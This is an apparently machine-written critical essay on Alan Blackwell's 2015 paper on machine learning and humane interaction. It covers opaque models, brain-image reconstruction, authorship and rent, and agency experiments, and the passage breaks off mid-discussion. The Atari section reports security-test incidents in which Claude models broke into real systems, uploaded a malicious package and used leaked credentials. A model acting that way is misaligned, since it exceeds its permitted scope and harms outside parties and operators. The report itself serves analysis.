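# Alan Blackwell's "Interacting with an Inferred World": machine learning and humane computing

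## The central claim: from written rules to inferred models

Alan Blackwell works at the University of Cambridge in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies and designs how people use computers. In *Interacting with an Inferred World* (2015), Blackwell argued that machine learning changes what it means to use a computer. Instead of following rules written by programmers, a machine learning system behaves according to a statistical model fitted to data. People supply much of that data, and the model predicts what they will do or want, but they can neither read the model nor change it directly. The "inferred world" is the world as people experience it through such models. Blackwell returned to several of these ideas in a 2024 book, *Moral Codes*.

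The paper appeared in the proceedings of Critical Alternatives, a conference in Aarhus, Denmark, on 17–21 August 2015. Aarhus has hosted such a conference every ten years since 1975. The early meetings dealt with computers at work. By 2015, as Bertelsen, Halskov and colleagues (2015) explain in their *Foreword*, computing had spread into health, leisure, culture and intimacy, and the organisers wanted papers about all of these areas. They accepted 21 of 71 submissions, and around 200 people came. Aarhus University's *Highlights from the Critical Alternatives Conference* called the event far more political than HCI conferences usually are.

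### A mail filter, written and learned

Someone who wants a mail program to catch junk can write a rule that moves a message to the junk folder if the subject line contains "prize" and the sender is not in the address book. Anyone who can read the rule can tell why a message disappeared, and can edit the rule if it catches the wrong mail. Symbolic AI worked like this on a much larger scale. People wrote down knowledge as explicit rules and symbols, and the program reasoned with them. Researchers now call this approach GOFAI, for "Good Old-Fashioned AI".

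The other way is to let the program work from past mail. It counts how often each word occurs in messages that the user has marked as junk and in messages that the user has kept. If "prize" occurs in 20 per cent of the junk and 1 per cent of the rest, it multiplies the odds that a new message is junk by 20. If "thesis" occurs in 1 per cent of the junk and 10 per cent of the rest, it divides the odds by 10. Together, the two words double the odds. Nobody wrote a rule about either word, and the program calculated these numbers from the messages the user marked and kept. A user who dislikes the result has to mark more messages and wait for the numbers to change.

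The calculation is easy to follow with two words, but a working filter may use tens of thousands. Many models also combine their inputs in ways far more complicated than multiplication.

### From situated cognition to humane interaction

HCI and AI developed together, both drawing on psychology and computer science, and many early HCI researchers, including Blackwell, had degrees in AI or cognitive science. Blackwell describes symbolic AI as HCI's "quarrelsome sibling". The disagreement intensified during the 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that applied specialists' knowledge in the form of written rules. Critics included Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores (*Understanding Computers and Cognition*, 1986) and Lucy Suchman (*Plans and Situated Actions*, 1987). On Blackwell's account, their concerns differed, but they all objected that symbolic problem-solving left out social context,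 the body and action in the world. A program that plans each step in advance works poorly in settings where people improvise. AI researchers grouped these objections under the term "situated cognition", the view that thought and action depend on body, setting and social context.

Blackwell then lays that period beside the one in which he was writing:

| | The 1980s and 1990s | The 2000s and 2010s |
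|---|---|---|
| Where evidence about the mind came from | Laboratory experiments in psychology | Brain scans |
| Field in which the disciplines met | Cognitive science | Neuroscience |
| Technical work | Symbolic AI | Machine learning |
| What companies hoped to profit from | Expert systems | Big data |
| What critics should ask about | Situated cognition | Humane interaction |

The last row contains the main argument. The old complaint doesn't apply to machine learning, because its models come from information collected in the real world, including social networks and online shops. But that information is mostly about people, so Blackwell asks what happens to them when they become its source. He thought this question more urgent than the old one because few members of the public ever used an expert system, whereas by 2015 millions used Google's search ranking, Amazon's recommendations and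 predictive text every day.

The analogy is looser than it looks in the table. The critics of the 1980s criticized symbolic AI as incompetent, and an engineer could in principle answer them by building a system that coped better. But the charge of inhumanity is a moral one, so a more competent system doesn't answer it. If that competence comes from collecting more data about more people, it may make the problem worse.

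Blackwell addresses the paper to the "critical technical practitioner", a phrase that goes back to Philip Agre, an AI researcher who wanted technical researchers to examine their own assumptions as they worked. In *Double Binds and Double Blinds*, another paper at the same 2015 Aarhus conference, Khovanskaya, Baumer and Sengers recount that Agre and a fellow graduate student at MIT published a new way of constructing AI programs in 1987. AI researchers enthusiastically adopted the technique but ignored the critique of their field's view of human activity. Critical technical practice was taken up in HCI instead, where Paul Dourish named it as a major inspiration for his book *Where the Action Is*. The same could happen to Blackwell's project, since his paper ends with design suggestions that engineers could adopt while ignoring the politics.

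### How unreadable is an inferred model?

Blackwell relies on the statistician Leo Breiman for the claim that inferred models are hard to interpret. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statistics into two cultures. The first, which he said included 98 per cent of statisticians, assumes a particular kind of mechanism behind the data, such as a straight-line relationship, and estimates its parameters. The second treats the mechanism as unknown and looks for any function that predicts well on data held back for testing. Breiman gave a single decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave a random forest, which combines the predictions of perhaps a hundred randomised trees by majority vote, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

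Blackwell takes from this that predictive accuracy matters more than interpretability. That is only half of Breiman's position, because Breiman rejected the choice between them. He wanted reliable information about how inputs relate to outputs, and he thought that an unreadable model could provide it. One of his examples uses the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each patient. Logistic regression, a readable method that doctors liked, got 17.4 per cent of test cases wrong and misleadingly suggested that variables 7 and 11 were the important ones. Using those two alone raised the error rate to 22.9 per cent, which is worse than predicting that every patient survives (20.6 per cent). A random forest, which is unreadable, got 12.3 per cent wrong. To find out which variables its predictions depended on, Breiman scrambled the values of one variable at a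 time and measured how much the errors grew. Variables 12 and 17 stood out, and either of them alone gave an error rate of 14.3 per cent.

Blackwell also makes a smaller slip with Breiman's phrase "complex, mysterious, and, at least, partly unknowable". Breiman was describing nature, the process that produces the data. Blackwell first quotes the phrase in that sense but later applies it to the statistical model. This matters little, since Breiman thought accurate models were "only slightly less inscrutable than nature's" own black box.

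Blackwell mentions in passing that Breiman has critics, and the journal printed several of their responses alongside his article. David Cox accepted that black-box prediction may be best for tasks like real-time flood forecasting, but argued that predicting under changed conditions requires some understanding of the underlying process. Bradley Efron remarked that complicated methods are harder to criticise than simple ones. He had statisticians in mind, but the remark applies with more force to a person who wants to contest a model's inference about them.

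The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Peter Norvig have argued over a related question. At a symposium at MIT in 2011, Chomsky complained that researchers doing statistical work on language counted approximating "unanalyzed data" as a success. Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, replied that such models work and that the tidy alternatives are often wrong. His smallest example is the spelling rule "I before E except after C". In a trillion words of English text, "CIE" (as in "science", "society" and "ancient") is almost three times as common as "CEI". The rule "I before E" is right 79.3 per cent of the time, and adding "except after C" lowers its accuracy to 75.3 per cent. Norvig conceded that a model of all four-letter sequences, though far more accurate, would give no concise insight into how spelling works. He also accepted that nobody can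 understand billions of parameters by inspecting them one at a time, but argued that researchers can still learn from where a model succeeds and fails.

Norvig also distinguishes trained models from opaque ones, a distinction that Blackwell's argument needs but tends to blur. A model is opaque because of its size and form, not simply because it was learned from data. Newton's law of gravitation is a trained model in the strict sense, because physicists estimate its constant from experimental data, but any student can read it. A model that predicts each word from the previous two, with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, needs a quadrillion numbers.

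Chomsky and Norvig were arguing about science, whereas Blackwell worries about the user, who deals with the world through a model that "purports to explain the user, yet cannot explain itself". The techniques that Breiman and Norvig recommend are little help to that user. Breiman needed the patients' records, the random forest and the freedom to run it repeatedly, and an ordinary user of a commercial product has none of these. The premise that models are opaque therefore holds up well if it concerns what users can find out, but much less well if it concerns what anyone could.

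### The argument and the meaning of "humane"

Blackwell does not set his argument out in numbered steps, but it comes to this:

1. The behaviour of a machine-learning system comes from data, much of it about people.
2. Those people cannot read the model that results.
3. The system therefore treats them as sources of data.
4. Treating people as sources of data is inhumane.

Blackwell never defines "humane", so its meaning has to be inferred from how he uses it. In the introduction, systems are inhumane when their designers neglect the "individual, social and political consequences of technical decisions". In the discussion of money, the word concerns the economic exploitation of many people by a few. Later, systems become less humane as the link between their behaviour and human activity grows obscure, which makes them less accountable, closed to legal inspection and resistant to users' direct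 requests. More humane systems would reveal the features they base their judgements on. In the conclusion, Blackwell calls for a philosophy that puts labour, identity and human rights at the centre. Across these uses, humane interaction means computing that respects people's work, identity, rights and control over their own actions.

A system can meet one part of Blackwell's standard and fail another. A company could publish every detail of a model and still pay nothing to the people whose work went into it, or pay them all fairly for a model that nobody can read. The standard works as a list of things to check, but it gives no way of ranking two systems that fail on different items.

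Blackwell dramatises the last step of his argument by reversing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a human from a computer by conversation. He asks what follows if the judge cannot tell them apart "because the human has become too much like a computer", rather than because the computer seems human enough. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and critic of AI whom Blackwell does not cite, had made the same reversal earlier in *One Half a Manifesto*, on the website Edge. Lanier wrote that Turing assumed a computer that passes must have become smarter, when the human might equally have become less intelligent. His example was Americans who borrow money they do not need to give a credit-scoring program the kind of data that raises their rating, and so make themselves stupid to make the software seem smart.

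Lanier's version fits the image better because his borrowers change their conduct to suit a machine, whereas the people who supply data in Blackwell's version may not change. Someone who buys a kettle online, for example, supplies data to a recommendation system without becoming more like a computer. Lanier's case also shows that the harm does not depend on the model being opaque. Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, commenting on Breiman, described how its engineers had built scorecards from data since the 1960s, using characteristics chosen to be interpretable, such as how often a customer had fallen more than two months behind. Borrowers could adjust their conduct to improve their scores because they had some idea of what the scores measured.

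The weak point in Blackwell's argument is the step from "source of data" to "inhumane". He writes that "reducing humans to acting as data sources is fundamentally inhumane", but people can supply data without being reduced to that role. The owner of the mail filter marks junk, and also reads, answers and deletes mail as she pleases. The hepatitis patients supplied data and were still patients, whose records might help the next person with the disease. A narrower claim avoids this objection: a system reduces people to data sources when supplying data is the only way they can affect what it does. That is true of some products, but not of a mail program that learns from its user and also accepts written rules. On this view, whether a system is inhumane depends on its design, which suits Blackwell's practical aims better than a verdict on machine learning as a whole.

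Rule-based software was also opaque to most of its users. Few people ever saw the source code of a word processor, and fewer could have read it. Blackwell concedes something close to this early on when he calls thermostats and sat-navs "somewhat mysterious to their users", and he disclaims any nostalgia for a golden age of symbolic transparency. But when a written rule misfired, a programmer could find the line responsible and explain it to a customer or a court. With a large inferred model, there may be no such line to find. Users have therefore lost less than the paper sometimes implies, and less than the people who might have answered on their behalf.

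### Neglect, malice and Atari

Blackwell wrote that the danger of AI was systems that are inhumane because their designers neglected the consequences, not machines that become "maliciously intelligent". He was writing at a time of public alarm about AI, which he thought was misplaced. His opening cites a news headline about Bill Gates calling AI a threat, and a Cambridge research centre that listed it among dangers to human survival.

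Blackwell was equally unenthusiastic about the most striking result of the day, a DeepMind program that had learned to play early Atari video games with little human guidance beyond the score. Enthusiasts expected such programs to act in the real world next. Blackwell recalled that symbolic AI had also begun in "toy worlds", which researchers abandoned when operating outside them proved overwhelmingly harder. He thought this "quite obviously" applied to Atari. He was concerned instead about the use of similar algorithms in parts of society that work like scored games, such as corporate finance, audience ratings and welfare benefits.

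By 2026 AI agents were acting in real computer systems for hours at a stretch, and some have done damage. They were developed from models trained on vast amounts of human writing rather than directly from Atari-playing systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

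These incidents do not fit neatly into either of Blackwell's two kinds of danger. Human neglect played a part, because the environments were open to the internet and none of the instructions specified which systems were in bounds. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It also faults the models for pursuing the task recklessly and for interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide what had happened, so "malice" does not describe the models' behaviour. But the incidents also differ from the neglect Blackwell described, in which the harm comes from what designers overlook and the system has no will of its own. The two dangers can occur together, and a careless mistake by operators can do more harm as systems become more capable.

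Blackwell wanted critics of deep learning to ask about the status of the "model world" in which a system acquires its competence, and he expected skill gained in such a toy world to fail outside it. In all four incidents, the skill carried over well enough to breach real systems. But in two of the three that Anthropic studied most closely, the models described the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. One of the two models eventually recognized its mistake and stopped.

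## Authorship, attribution and reward: whose work a model contains

Blackwell's main example is an experiment unrelated to user interfaces. In 2011 Shinji Nishimoto, Jack Gallant and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Reconstructing visual experiences from brain activity evoked by natural movies*. They measured people's brain activity as they watched film clips and used it to produce blurry moving pictures that resembled the clips. The public took this for a mind-reading machine. Blackwell asks how much of the resemblance came from the participant's brain, and how much from other people's films and from whoever was looking at the result.

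### The film reconstruction

Gallant described the procedure in notes to a film on Labocine (2011), and the neuroscientist Christof Koch explained it for a general audience in Scientific American's *How Neuroscientists Observe Brains Watching Movies*. It had four steps:

1. Three members of the team each lay in a scanner and watched about two hours of short film extracts.
2. For each of several thousand points in the brain, the researchers fitted a model that predicted activity at that point from the shapes and movement on the screen.
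3. The same three people watched new clips while the scanner recorded their brain activity.
4. The researchers collected about 18 million seconds (5,000 hours) of other video from YouTube and used the models to predict the activity each clip would cause. They chose the 100 clips whose predicted activity was closest to the recorded activity, and averaged them into one picture.

Blackwell gets two details wrong in his accepted manuscript. He writes that the team used EEG, which records electrical signals through the scalp, but they used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), as Perogamvros (2013) also reports in *Consciousness and the Invention of Morel*. fMRI tracks changes in blood supply, which lag seconds behind neural activity, but it can distinguish between regions of the brain the size of a pea. Blackwell also writes that the system compared readings taken while people watched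 the films in the database, but nobody watched those YouTube clips in the scanner. The models predicted the brain activity for them, and could have done so for any other clip, so the system was more general than a lookup table of recordings.

Blackwell's criticism of the picture doesn't depend on either detail. The original frame in the example he prints shows Steve Martin, and the reconstruction shows a murky figure that reminds Blackwell of Goya or Turner. The figure has dark hair, not white like Martin's, and lacks his white shirt. Blackwell can make out for certain only a person on the right of the frame. He suggests that a very crude model that registered only which side of the screen a face was on might have been enough. An average of 100 scenes with a face on the right would still look like cinema, because directors conventionally place a face about two-thirds of the way across and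 have it look inward.

Blackwell also suspects showmanship in the choice to average 100 clips. An average of one or two would have made it obvious that they came from the wrong film, and an average of 10,000 would have been a brown smear. The team did have a technical reason to use more than a few. xcorr's neuroscience blog post *decoding fmri activity evoked by natural movies* (2011) explains that they first tried weighting each clip by its probability, but this usually averaged only two or three clips. That doesn't explain why they settled on 100 rather than 50 or 200. Gallant told Bard (2011) that the clips were "a sort of palette of paints".

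The crude model, however, is incompatible with the study's own results. In one test, the researchers took each second of recorded activity and had the system find the matching moment in 486 seconds of film. For one viewer, it came within a second of the right moment 464 times (95 per cent), compared with less than 1 per cent for guessing. With a million candidate clips, accuracy was still above 75 per cent for all three viewers. A model that registers only a face on the left, a face on the right or no face could sort those clips into just three groups, while picking out a single clip takes as much information as the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions.

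Blackwell is still right that nobody could learn this from the picture. He was also judging a single frame, which leaves out much of what the model did well. According to xcorr, reconstructions were considerably poorer when the model ignored motion.

### Sharper pictures and misplaced credit

More recent systems produce sharp, realistic images, and the case against some of them is stronger than Blackwell's case against the 2011 study. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined two methods that convert fMRI data into numerical descriptions of an image and its caption, then give these to a diffusion model, a program that generates pictures. The developers of one method generated five pictures for each test image and presented the one most similar to the original. Shirakawa and colleagues scrambled the brain data until it contained no information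 about the images, followed the same procedure, and still got convincing pictures.

Part of the explanation is that the test photographs came from the same groups as the training ones, about 40 in all, such as giraffes, airplanes and tennis. When the researchers removed a group from the training data, the system often failed to place any test image from that group correctly. On another dataset, designed to avoid such overlap, the methods turned even simple geometric shapes into realistic scenes. Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly sort brain activity into familiar categories, and the diffusion model generates the rest.

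They did not test the 2011 system, which chose its clips by brain activity rather than by their likeness to the answer. They warn that identification scores can mislead, because a system that had failed to recognise a category could still beat chance at choosing between two images. The 2011 test is much harder to pass by luck, since it offered up to a million candidates.

Researchers can also reconstruct a film without assembling it from other films. Bauer, Margrie and Clopath (2026), in *Movie reconstruction from mouse visual cortex activity*, started with a blank grey video and adjusted its pixels until the activity predicted by their model matched recordings from about 8,000 neurons in a mouse. The results had a correlation of 0.57 with the original films, where 1 is a perfect match. They note that the most successful methods for humans still rely on generating images with similar content,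 and that the pixel-by-pixel resemblance remains fairly low.

Blackwell explains the public's enthusiasm with an idea from *The Shape of Actions* (1998) by Harry Collins and Martin Kusch, who called it "Repair, Attribution and all That". People mend a machine's faulty output, often without noticing, and then credit the machine with the result. A doctor who reads "new monia" in an automatic transcript takes it to mean "pneumonia" and thinks the software did well. Someone shown a smudge next to a picture of Steve Martin sees Martin in the smudge and believes the computer found his image in a brain.

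This works better for blurry pictures than for sharp ones. A sharp picture of a giraffe leaves the viewer nothing to fill in, even if the person in the scanner saw a quite different giraffe. In the best-of-five procedure, the researchers had also done some of this work before anyone else saw the pictures.

Blackwell argues that crediting the machine overlooks the people who did the work. Users of rule-based software can treat the interface as a message from its designer, but an inferred model's behaviour comes from many people whom users do not see. For example, the 2011 pictures consisted entirely of video that strangers had put on YouTube.

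### The John Lennon filter

Symbolic AI kept data and programs apart, and the law still distinguishes content from services. Blackwell argues that machine learning blurs this distinction, because a model's behaviour comes from its data. He describes a model as, in one sense, an index of the works used to train it.

Shirakawa and colleagues describe a case where this is almost literally true. Many brain-decoding systems use linear regression to convert a brain scan into a list of numbers describing an image. For a new scan, the predicted description is

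ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

Here y₁ to y_N are the descriptions of the N training images, and the weights m₁ to m_N depend on how the new scan relates to the training scans. The system can only mix these descriptions, so if every training image shows a giraffe or an airplane, a scan of someone looking at a bicycle will yield a mixture of giraffe and airplane.

But a mixture can be very flexible if its ingredients are varied enough. In 2008, Miyawaki and colleagues trained a system on 400 random black-and-white patterns in a 10-by-10 grid. It learned to predict the contrast in each part of the grid, and by combining these predictions it could reconstruct crosses and letters that were not in its training data. Describing the system as an index of those 400 patterns would leave out most of what it could do.

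Blackwell illustrates his idea with Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel", about a library of every possible book in an alphabet of 25 characters. Its catalogue would have to contain the full text of each book to distinguish it from others that differ by one letter. In a real library, a short shelf mark is enough to identify one book among millions. An index contains a book only if someone could rebuild the book from it. That is possible with a search index that records the position of every word, but not with a table of how often each word occurs.

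The paper's best example is an imaginary audio filter trained on a single song, John Lennon's "Imagine". The filter would select the sounds that make up the song from enough random noise, and if given another song, would let through only the parts that resemble "Imagine". Blackwell thinks this filter is "not far from being a copy". He then asks what happens if the training data are two Lennon songs, or everything the Beatles recorded. The filter would come to represent all possible Lennon songs, including ones Lennon never wrote.

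Blackwell leaves open where copying ends, and the number of songs alone can't determine it. A three-minute song takes up about 3 megabytes as a compressed audio file, so 200 songs take up about 600 megabytes. A 10-megabyte filter cannot hold all of them, so it has to keep mostly what they have in common, such as the sound of a voice or a habit of moving between certain chords. But it could still hold two or three songs almost whole, perhaps because they appeared many times in the training data, so it could be a copy of "Imagine" but not of "Help!".

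In November 2025, courts in London and Munich decided whether AI models contained copies of the works they were trained on. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. On 4 November, the High Court in London held that the model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because it did not store them. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom.

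A week later, the Munich Regional Court found against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the memorisation was itself a form of reproduction, even though the words existed in the models only as numerical values.

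These were first-instance rulings under different laws, and they contradict each other less than their outcomes suggest. Both courts asked whether the model still contained the works, and in the Munich case the model had reproduced lyrics. By that standard, the one-song Lennon filter is a copy of its song, and the larger filter is a copy of whichever songs it can reproduce. Neither ruling gives songwriters a claim to new songs in their style.

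The Munich case also fits a point that Blackwell took from forensic musicology, the expert comparison of music in legal disputes. Courts need something they can compare symbol by symbol, so melodies that can be written down as notes are easy to defend, and so are lyrics. A distinctive production technique is almost impossible to protect without separate evidence of its origin.

Music licensing treats samples and tools in opposite ways. Anyone who releases a record containing any fragment of another recording has to credit it and pay for it, but the inventor of the fuzzbox, a guitar distortion device, owns no part of the songs people play through it. A model works like a tool and is made from recordings, so either rule could apply. Blackwell adds that large models are difficult or impossible to "run backward" to identify the contributors. Some inferred models do make this possible. The 2011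 system produced a list of exactly 100 clips, each responsible for a hundredth of the picture, and the regression formula gives each training image a weight. Whoever builds a system like these can therefore choose whether to credit the contributors.

### Rent, and whether learning is taking

Blackwell then moves from credit to money. He calls attribution an inalienable human right, citing Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The article protects authors' "moral and material interests", but it also gives everyone the right to enjoy the arts and share in scientific progress, so it supports the songwriter without clearly ruling out the model.

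Blackwell's economic argument concerns rent, which is income from controlling access to something rather than from producing it. He takes the idea of "cognitive capitalism" from Carlo Vercellone, in which the owners of models and indexes charge for access to value that other people's work created. Matteo Pasquinelli applied this idea to PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links between them. Every link is a small judgement by the person who made it. In Blackwell's terms, Google is a rentier of digital content rather than its proprietor, because it combines these judgements into a ranking and earns money from the ranking's users without owning the pages or paying the people who linked them.

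Blackwell draws on Martin Scherzinger for a comparison with the enclosures, in which British aristocrats fenced off common grazing land. Scherzinger argued that the digital public domain respects authorship in name only, while giving companies free access to people's work. He also noted that information from the global South tends to enter a public domain run from the North, and that the South then pays the North for services built on it. Blackwell expected a proposed trade treaty between the EU and the United States to make this worse by letting companies sue governments whose laws obstructed them. His argument does not depend on the treaty, which never came into force.

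The comparison with enclosure fails in an important way, because villagers who lost their common could no longer graze their animals on it, while a songwriter whose lyrics go into a model still has the lyrics. Any loss comes later, when people use the model instead of the songs or can find the songs only through a company that charges for access. Some of what the company earns is also payment for real work, since it has to hire engineers and buy computers, and Blackwell gives no way of separating that part from the rent.

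Defenders of machine learning can go further and deny that the model takes anything. People learn to write songs by listening to songs. Someone who learned from the Beatles and writes in their style owes them no royalties, because copyright protects particular works, not ideas or styles. If a model picks up only general patterns, it learns as musicians do, and requiring payment for this would restrict part of the common culture that Blackwell wants to protect.

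I find this persuasive as a reply to the claim that every model is a copy of its sources.

It does not cover works that a model can reproduce, since a musician who records "Imagine" has to pay too. It also barely affects the rent argument. PageRank would be just as profitable if it contained no copy of any page, and a musician's learning, unlike a company's model, cannot serve millions of customers at once. A company could remove every memorised lyric from its model and still collect the same income, so copyright is a poor remedy for the inequality that concerns Blackwell.

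Blackwell proposes a remedy only briefly. He wants to reconsider the role of the state, and suggests that public service broadcasters should be able to "establish and protect genuine public value in the public domain", but he doesn't explain how. A broadcaster might, for example, train a model on its archive and offer it to the public that paid for the programmes. It would first have to agree terms with the writers and performers, who often keep rights in their work. A national broadcaster would also be competing with companies that, by Blackwell's account, operate across borders and make national jurisdictions irrelevant.

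### The people who write the labels

Besides authors and musicians, the people who label training examples contribute work to many models, for instance by naming the objects in photographs. Researchers call these labels the "ground truth" and train the model to reproduce them. Blackwell describes the resulting model as "essentially a summary of those expert judgments", so whoever wrote the labels is one of its authors.

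Blackwell doubts that the labels deserve to be called truth. When an example is ambiguous, researchers often leave it out, or the expert picks one label without noticing the ambiguity. Suppose three people label a comment, two as a joke and one as an insult. If the researchers keep only the majority's label, the model learns that the comment is a joke, and the training data contains no record of the disagreement.

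Labels are also expensive, so researchers tend to use whatever labelled data is available. For example, Blackwell writes that the most common model for identifying nouns, verbs and other parts of speech was trained on text from the *Wall Street Journal*, and that it makes more mistakes with people who don't talk like the newspaper. He thinks it unlikely that anyone would pay experts to label the street speech of a Brazilian favela.

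A cheaper option is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market where people do small tasks for pay. Blackwell says it was formally available only to workers in North America when it opened, so models could carry American assumptions to the rest of the world. He connects this with an image of black and yellow patterns that researchers had generated to make a classifier label it a school bus. American school buses are black and yellow, and Blackwell suggests that the classifier might fail in countries where school buses look different.

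The school bus example is weaker evidence about labelling than Blackwell implies. A worker in Delhi would probably also label a photograph of a yellow American bus "school bus". The bias may have come from the choice of photographs, in which case more diverse labellers would not have removed it. The *Wall Street Journal* example has the same ambiguity, because the newspaper supplied the sentences and the experts supplied the labels.

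Labellers also have different complaints from songwriters. Mechanical Turk workers agreed to do the work and were paid, however little, so they have less reason to object that someone took it. Their stronger objections are that they were badly paid and uncredited, and that they had no say in how others used their work.

People's written work also contributes to the supposed mind-reading machines. The newer methods that Shirakawa and colleagues tested learned to connect brain scans with written captions, an average of five per photograph. To test the methods on the second dataset, which had no captions, the researchers had to recruit people online to write them.

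## Agency and identity: what prediction does to the person predicted

Blackwell also claims that when a model predicts people's behaviour, the prediction weakens their sense of controlling their own actions, and comparison with other people's data pulls them toward the average. He relies on an experiment that he and four colleagues published in 2012 for the first claim. He cites no experiment for the second, but researchers have since run several relevant ones.

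### Feeling, judgement and power

"Agency" can mean at least three things here. The feeling of agency accompanies an action as it happens, without reflection, and is how people know they moved the mouse themselves. The judgement of agency comes afterwards, when someone thinks back and concludes "I caused that". Actual power is the ability to get what one wants, whatever one feels or concludes.

People's sense of control can differ from the control they actually have. Gamblers bet more when they start the gamble themselves, although the odds are the same. Someone who programs the heating to come on at six controls it, and would say so if asked, but doesn't feel in control when it starts while she is asleep.

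HCI researchers often leave unclear what they mean by agency. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, reviewed 161 papers and found that only 58 gave an explicit definition. Eighty papers dealt only with people's material ability to act, and 46 only with their experience. Blackwell moves between the two, starting with a feeling of agency that psychologists measure in the laboratory and going on to people who cannot control a system at all and to self-determination as a human right. Evidence about the feeling does not establish his claims about control or rights.

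### How intentional binding works

Asking people whether they felt in control gives their judgement of the feeling, so psychologists measure the feeling itself indirectly. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported that people perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. They called this intentional binding. When something else moves a person's finger, the gap tends to seem longer than it is.

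Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012) brought the method into HCI in *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*. In their first experiment, 18 people watched a small clock whose hand went round every 2.56 seconds. They pressed a button, which caused a beep a quarter of a second later, and reported where the hand had been at the press or at the beep. Compared with trials in which the press or the beep occurred alone, they placed the press about 7 milliseconds later and the beep about 36 milliseconds earlier. The gap therefore seemed 43 milliseconds shorter, about 207 instead of 250. When people tapped their own arm instead of a button, it seemed 109 milliseconds shorter, which the researchers interpreted as a stronger sense of agency. In a simpler version, people estimate how long the gap lasted.

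But two events may seem closer together in time whenever people think one caused the other, even if nobody intended either. Suzuki and colleagues tested this in virtual reality in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019). Participants pressed a button, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw it go down by itself. Binding was as strong when the virtual hand pressed the button as when participants did, even though they reported more agency when they pressed it themselves.

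Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, failed to reproduce this. In their first experiment, 26 people estimated the gap at 271 milliseconds on average when they pressed the button, 335 when the virtual hand did, and 308 when the button moved by itself, which favours intention. By contrast, Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026), in *The sense of agency in near and far space*, found no more binding when participants pressed a key voluntarily than when an experimenter pushed their finger onto it. Both kinds of press made the gap seem shorter than it did when participants only watched.

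Kong and colleagues also warn that an underestimate alone does not show binding, because people misjudge short intervals for many reasons. Researchers have to compare voluntary actions with a suitable baseline. In Wiesing and Zimmermann's study, for example, the true gaps averaged 467 milliseconds, and people underestimated them heavily even when they had done nothing.

Researchers sometimes trust the measure too much. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, another virtual-reality study, the researchers found no binding and concluded that the participants had no implicit sense of agency, but the measure may equally well have failed.

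### The mouse pointer experiment

Blackwell writes that the 2012 work by Coyle and colleagues shows that predictions based on machine learning "reduce the user's sense of agency in his or her own actions", referring to their second experiment. In it, 24 people chose one of two targets and used a mouse to hit it as quickly and accurately as they could. A beep followed 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds later, and they estimated the delay. In three of the four conditions, the computer pulled the pointer toward the nearest target. In the condition with the most assistance, it carried the pointer there even if the person stopped moving the mouse. Each person completed 36 trials in each condition.

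| Assistance | Strength of pull | Average error in estimating the delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −16.78 ms |
| Mild | 3 | −16.32 ms |
| Medium | 6 | +9.93 ms |
| High | 9 | +4.53 ms |

The researchers interpreted lower estimates as greater agency. They had expected agency to decline gradually as assistance increased, but mild assistance made no measurable difference. The estimates rose by a statistically significant 26 milliseconds between mild and medium assistance, then did not change significantly between medium and high. Coyle and colleagues suggested that there may be a tipping point below which a computer can help people without weakening their sense of control.

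The evidence for a tipping point is weak. The overall test across the four levels only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05), and the experiment had no baseline of involuntary movements. The researchers compared only neighbouring levels, so they did not directly compare high assistance with none.

Coyle's group later wrote, in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), that a low level of assistance supports agency and high levels reduce it. This summary is closer to the original result than Blackwell's, which omits the mild condition. "Supports" slightly overstates the finding, since mild assistance preserved the sense of agency without increasing it.

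A bigger problem with Blackwell's summary is that the experiment involved no machine learning. The pull came from a fixed formula, which the researchers chose for its simplicity and applied in the same way to every participant.

The experiment also did not test Blackwell's explanation. He argues that a system that predicts its user becomes harder for the user to predict, as when autocorrect produces a baffling word. Coyle and colleagues designed their task so that the computer would almost never mistake the person's intention, and left the effect of mistakes to later research. Any loss of agency they measured therefore arose while the computer was doing what the person wanted, so if that loss is real, more accurate prediction would not remove it.

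It is also hard to say how much such a loss matters. Blackwell introduces the subject with schizophrenia, in which people may feel that an outside force is moving their hand. A shift of 26 milliseconds in guessing when a beep will sound is far from that experience. Few people would call a button inhumane, yet in the first experiment binding was 67 milliseconds weaker with a button than with a tap on the arm. The two experiments used different methods, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

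### Giving a computer instructions

People increasingly use computers by telling them what to do. Didion and colleagues studied this in two online experiments, with a task much simpler than anything an AI assistant does.

In the first experiment, 35 people pressed either an arrow key to choose a direction or the space bar to let the computer choose one at random. They then heard a beep, a synthetic voice named the direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. Participants perceived the gap between the key press and the beep as shorter than it was, and the gap between the voice and the movement as longer than it was. Their average error for the gap between the beep and the voice did not differ significantly from zero. Whether they chose the direction themselves made no difference to how they perceived any of the gaps.

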